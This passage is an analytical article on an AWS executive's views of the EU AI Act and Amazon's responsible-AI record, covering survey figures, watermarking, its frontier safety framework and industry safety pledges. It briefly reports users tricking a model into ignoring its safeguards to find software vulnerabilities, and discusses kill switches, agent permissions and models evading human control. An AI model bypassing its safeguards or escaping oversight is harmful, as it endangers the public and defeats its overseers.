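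Neither number measures the cost of the AI Act. AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) describes the 40% as "compliance-related costs", which can include data protection, cybersecurity and industry-specific rules. When AWS published it in June 2025, only the Act's bans and a duty to train staff about AI were in force, so much of the 40% must come from other laws. The 40% is also an estimate by executives, who may disagree about whether a secure backup system, for example, counts as compliance or ordinary IT.

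Businesses that were unsure about the rules planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than businesses that understood them. AWS takes this to mean that uncertainty holds back investment, but a lack of interest in investing could equally explain the uncertainty. A bakery with no plans for AI has little reason to study the Act, so it would appear in the survey as both uncertain and unwilling to invest.

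AWS has a commercial interest in these findings beyond wanting lighter rules. Its 2025 post opens with the 68% and 40% figures, then recommends AWS tools and guidance to customers who need to comply.

### Why AWS finds so many more AI users than Eurostat

According to the 2026 AWS survey, 54% of European businesses use AI, up from 33% two years earlier. Of the businesses that use AI, 22% use it in advanced ways, such as building custom systems or embedding AI in core processes. That is about 12% of all European businesses.

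Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe*, which Google commissioned, reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Eurostat's figure for 2024 was 13.5%. The study explains that such estimates vary with the definition of AI and with how and when researchers question firms, and it treats Eurostat as a reliable basis.

The date can explain only part of the gap, since AWS's estimate for 2024 was already 42%, three times Eurostat's. Firm size does not easily explain it either. Eurostat leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, and small firms generally use AI less, so this should make its figure higher than AWS's.

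The definition probably matters more. Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies. The newsletter Superintelligence's *Special Report* (2026) says that AWS's 54% covers AI in any form, even email filters and spell-checkers. The online panels may also matter, because managers who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others. In the AWS survey, adoption is almost the same among large enterprises (53%) and small and medium-sized ones (54%). In William Fry's Irish survey, by contrast, 80% of large firms had invested in AI, but 70% of all businesses had not. This suggests that AWS counts many small firms that use AI only lightly.

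Both AWS and Eurostat found that adoption was rising quickly as the first parts of the Act took effect. It might have risen faster without the Act, but these figures don't show a general slowdown.

The survey's results on startups also point to causes other than regulation. Rubel's colleague Tanuja Randery warned in an interview with Yasmin and Sophia (2026), in *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*, that nearly four in ten European startups would consider leaving to grow. Among those, 56% cited better funding elsewhere and 40% cited more favourable or predictable regulation, according to Superintelligence. Still, when asked what would persuade them to stay, 65% chose clearer and more stable regulation. These answers describe what founders might do, and far fewer may actually move.

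A survey like this can show what executives worry about and, if the questions stay the same, whether they worry more each year. It cannot isolate the effect of one law. For that, researchers would need companies' actual spending before and after December 2027, and a comparison between firms with high-risk systems and similar firms without them.

### The case for the Act's duties

The survey also reports what businesses say compliance costs them, but not what the rules are worth to everyone else. The European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A person refused a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. Discrimination is already illegal, but a rejected applicant needs evidence to prove it. The Act's documentation and oversight rules require companies to create some of that evidence before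 anyone complains.

The Commission is defending its own law, but its argument does show why a duty can be valuable even when most companies that comply would have done no harm. It doesn't show that all the required paperwork is worthwhile. Because of the delay that industry welcomed, people whom recruitment software turns down before December 2027 won't have these protections.

In a sharper criticism, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned a parliamentary committee on AI against an "anti-regulation discourse" that would remove protections for fundamental rights in the interests of corporate profits (*AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*). The warning did not mention Rubel, and it applies only partly to her, since she supports risk-based rules and argues that responsibility builds trust. But complaints about complexity can lead to weaker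 protection even when the people complaining want only clearer rules. The commission's poll found that 73% of people in Ireland worried about AI's impact on society, and only 22% thought the government was regulating technology companies effectively.

The commission agrees with Rubel on one practical matter, the need for more clarity about how Ireland's system of several regulators will work. It is one of the nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, and it also asked for dedicated funding over several years for this work.

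## What does she mean by responsible AI, and what has Amazon committed to?

Rubel's case for responsible AI is largely commercial. She rejects the idea that companies must choose between caution and invention, and at an AWS conference in late 2025 she summed up her argument to Linehan: "Responsibility builds trust, trust drives adoption, and adoption is what unlocks innovation." She made the same argument to ITPro at that event and to Deslandes the following May. If she is right, companies have a business reason to build in safeguards even where no law requires them.

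### From responsibility to innovation

Safeguards can raise trust only if customers can see or check them. A hospital can't tell from a brochure whether a company tested its diagnostic tool on patients like the hospital's, so good advertising may win a company as much trust as careful testing. AWS executives now speak of "provable trust" (Faye, 2026, *AWS executives*). One of their methods is automated reasoning, which uses mathematical proof to show that software follows a stated rule. It could prove, for example, that a customer service system never pays a refund above a set limit, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to write down.

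Rubel gave her interviewers no evidence that safeguards raise trust. The closest she came was telling Linehan that when the public sector leads on AI adoption, "it inspires trust in citizens". This puts adoption before trust, the reverse of her usual order. The effect also depends on the system working. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

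The evidence that trust leads to adoption is mixed. Business use of AI is rising quickly across Europe, although most people in the Irish human rights commission's poll were worried about it. The managers who adopt AI and the public are different groups, but adoption can evidently grow without much public trust. People also use tools they distrust, because the tools save time or an employer expects it.

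Rubel's view of how much trust matters seems to vary. She told ITPro that trust was one of the biggest blockers to adoption after regulatory uncertainty. But when Deslandes asked what was holding businesses back, she named skills, investment and fragmented regulation.

Adoption doesn't reliably lead to innovation either, by her own account. She told Deslandes that many businesses use AI only for chatbots or simple productivity gains, like someone who owns a smartphone and only makes calls. Her examples of more ambitious use include the HALO Trust, which uses AI and drone images to clear landmines, and xFarm, which makes a farming app with more than 500,000 users in over 100 countries. Both appear in the Pioneers Project, an AWS series of stories about European organisations. She remembered a farmer who, after AI-assisted demining, could work his land again and send his children back to school.

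AWS presumably chose these organisations because they had succeeded, so their examples don't show how often adoption leads to such results. But demining fits her argument well. A missed mine can kill one of the charity's own staff, so the charity has a strong reason to reject a carelessly made tool and keep using a reliable one.

Her argument is weaker when a safeguard reduces sales. If a company makes its model refuse to look for flaws in software, criminals lose a tool, but so do security researchers, some of whom will switch to a less cautious rival.

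In June 2026 the US government forced a choice of this kind when its national security orders led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to shut down AI models worldwide. Officials were concerned that users could trick Anthropic's Fable 5 model into ignoring its safeguards and identifying software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns with officials, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so Jassy was putting some of Amazon's revenue at risk, although Amazon also makes competing models. Anthropic withdrew the models because of government orders, not because customers had lost trust. Rubel assumes that safety and sales rise together, so her argument is of little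 help in such cases.

### Built in, not bolted on

Rubel told Deslandes that responsibility should be "built in from the start". In her interviews, she mentions practical measures such as detecting bias in data, watermarking AI-generated content and training users.

Checking data for bias comes closest to her slogan, since a company can do it before training a model. A speech recognition developer might find that few of its recordings feature Senegalese accents, collect more, and then compare the finished system's error rates by accent. Bias is harder to correct when the data accurately record an unfair past. A bank's loan files may include many women and still reflect decades of refusing them credit. Software can reveal that pattern, but people have to decide what a fair result would be.

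Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains its answers to a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD hosts for the G7 group of rich countries. In its answer on harmful bias, Amazon says its engineers select the training data for Nova, its family of AI models, adjust the models with examples and human feedback, and filter both users' prompts and the models' answers. The filters are closer to "bolted on", because they work outside the model. They are sensible as an extra layer, but the answer includes no figures on how much bias remains. Amazon also points to a $20 million research programme on fairness, which it funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation. The programme produced 283 publications, but that number doesn't measure how fairly Nova treats people.

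On training, Rubel highlighted EdTIPS, an AWS programme that teaches AI literacy in Irish primary schools, and free online courses for adults that cover bias, fairness, privacy and security. Galetti (2026), in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, says Amazon as a whole is investing $2.5 billion to prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. That is at most $50 a person, which would pay for an online course but not for retraining in a new profession.

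A trained employee is more likely to notice when an AI system is wrong. Training does less for people affected by the system's decisions, such as a job applicant who never sees the software that rejected them. AWS also benefits commercially, since some of its programmes prepare people to work with the cloud computing services it sells.

### How watermarking works, and where it fails

In May 2024 Rubel told Irish legislators that the industry was considering a "watermark" to combat deepfakes, RTÉ reported. Amazon now identifies content from its own models in two ways.

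An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image or sound that people don't notice but matching software can detect. Amazon adds one to every image from Nova Canvas, every video from Nova Reel and all speech from Nova Sonic, and provides tools that check for it.

The other method is Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a file to show where its content came from. Amazon attaches this record to images from Nova Canvas and sits on the steering committee of the coalition that develops the standard.

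A signed record can hold more information than a watermark, but it disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, though heavy editing or a deliberate attack may destroy it. Amazon's G7 report gives no figures for how often its watermarks survive.

Amazon can mark only what its own models produce, which leaves a larger gap. Someone making a fake can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or download an open model and switch the marking off. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real.

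Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy*. A watermark would have helped only if the maker had used a tool that adds one and Facebook had checked for it before the video spread. The head of Ireland's Electoral Commission compared tackling such videos to "whack-a-mole", because they can appear anywhere on the internet (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*).

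A label makes little difference to some victims, because a fake sexual image humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows that AI made it. RTÉ's *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes* reports that Ireland's media regulator suggested the EU prohibit systems capable of making such images of real people without their consent. The EU has since adopted such a ban.

Rubel also told the legislators that AI could detect and remove child sexual abuse material. Unlike watermarking, this can work without cooperation from whoever made the images.

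### Amazon's framework for its most capable models

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Amazon, had published such plans, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

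The plan, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, sets a threshold for each of three dangerous capabilities:

- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model could help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge to discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
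- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of new models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the deciding factor is "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what people could get from a search engine or other public sources. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model.

Amazon tests each frontier model before release. It first measures the most the model can do and then, if necessary, checks whether the safeguards work. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Amazon promises not to deploy it until the safeguards are adequate.

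This is a clear procedure, but Amazon enforces it on itself. Two outside organizations helped assess a model called Nova Premier, but neither had the power to stop its release. METR commented on the framework and tested the model's ability to automate AI research, while Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, assessed the weapons risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five companies other than Amazon had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions. Amazon's framework also has no numerical thresholds and does not provide for an independent audit, but it does make clear who decides.

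The commitment also has two limits. It restricts deployment, but a model that automates AI research could do much of its work inside Amazon before release. Amazon would tighten security around such a model but doesn't promise to stop using it internally. The framework also applies only to models that Amazon develops, not those that AWS sells on behalf of Anthropic and others.

In 2025, California lawmakers passed SB 53, a bill that requires the largest developers to have such frameworks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. Amazon's revenue is far above that threshold, so whether the bill covers it depends on how much computing power it used to train its models.

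### The EU code of practice

Amazon was also among the first 26 companies to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, three weeks after it came out in July 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The code explains how companies can meet duties they already have under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). When it came out, CCIA Europe, a lobby group that represents Amazon and other large technology companies, criticised it as disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

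The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that Amazon signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that withdraws from the code still has to obey the law.

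| Commitment | What Amazon promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | To publish a plan for severe risks | No outside body with enforcement powers | Public criticism |
| Amazon's safety framework | Not to deploy a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards | Amazon's senior leaders, with outside testers for some risks | No penalty in the framework |
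| G7 reporting | To describe its safety practices | Amazon writes its own answers | Public criticism |
| EU code of practice | To follow the code's chapters on transparency, copyright and safety | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines if Amazon also breaks the AI Act |

### Amazon on the pace of AI

Other people at Amazon, not Rubel, have stated the company's position on how fast AI should advance. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, while those of Nvidia and Meta said that each company should assess and control its own risks, according to 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*.

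An Amazon spokesperson responded on 17 September that models should come out when they are "ready and safe to use", which requires rigorous testing and strong safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) noted that the company stopped short of calling for a slowdown. The statement resembles what Amazon already promises in its framework and leaves open who should decide when a model is safe.

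IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) names the spokesperson as Tom Parnell. Parnell added that there are risks if the industry doesn't do this collectively, which is close to the argument for a joint slowdown. A company that tests for six months may lose customers to a rival that tests for six days, so each has reason to want the others to wait too. Amazon drew a milder conclusion, saying it expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections.

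Amazon has a lot of money at stake. By April 2026 it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow if Anthropic meets commercial targets. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. A slowdown could reduce demand for AWS's computing power, although Anthropic itself asked for one.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went into more detail in a blog post on 23 November. He compared a "kill switch" for AI to a car's emergency brake, a last resort rather than the main protection. He wrote that trust "isn't built by making promises about our intentions" but by engineering systems whose outcomes stay under control. According to *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026), he wanted developers to stress-test their controls and monitor models continuously, and suggested that responsible development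 might include halting production of new models. He also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to the headline of *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026).

Garman's most concrete proposal is that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. If a clerk can't approve payments, the clerk's agent shouldn't be able to either. This limits the damage when an agent behaves in ways nobody intended. It doesn't help when the danger is what a model tells people, since a model can explain how to make a weapon without any special permissions. Garman's point about promises also applies to much of what Amazon has pledged to governments.

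### The risks she discusses

In her interviews, Rubel talks about bias, misinformation, fundamental rights and the exclusion of people who lack skills or access. She doesn't mention people losing control of AI, or catastrophic misuse such as a biological attack, in her interviews with Linehan, ITPro and Deslandes. All three were for the trade press and mostly about business, so she may have discussed these risks elsewhere. Amazon's framework does cover catastrophic misuse, but it has no separate threshold for a model that evades human control.

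Her argument from trust is weakest for these risks. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool may learn about the faults from its own patients and stop using it. A retailer that is happy with its chatbot cannot know that the same model helped a stranger attack a power grid, so it will probably keep trusting and paying for it. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to protect their customers than to protect everyone else.
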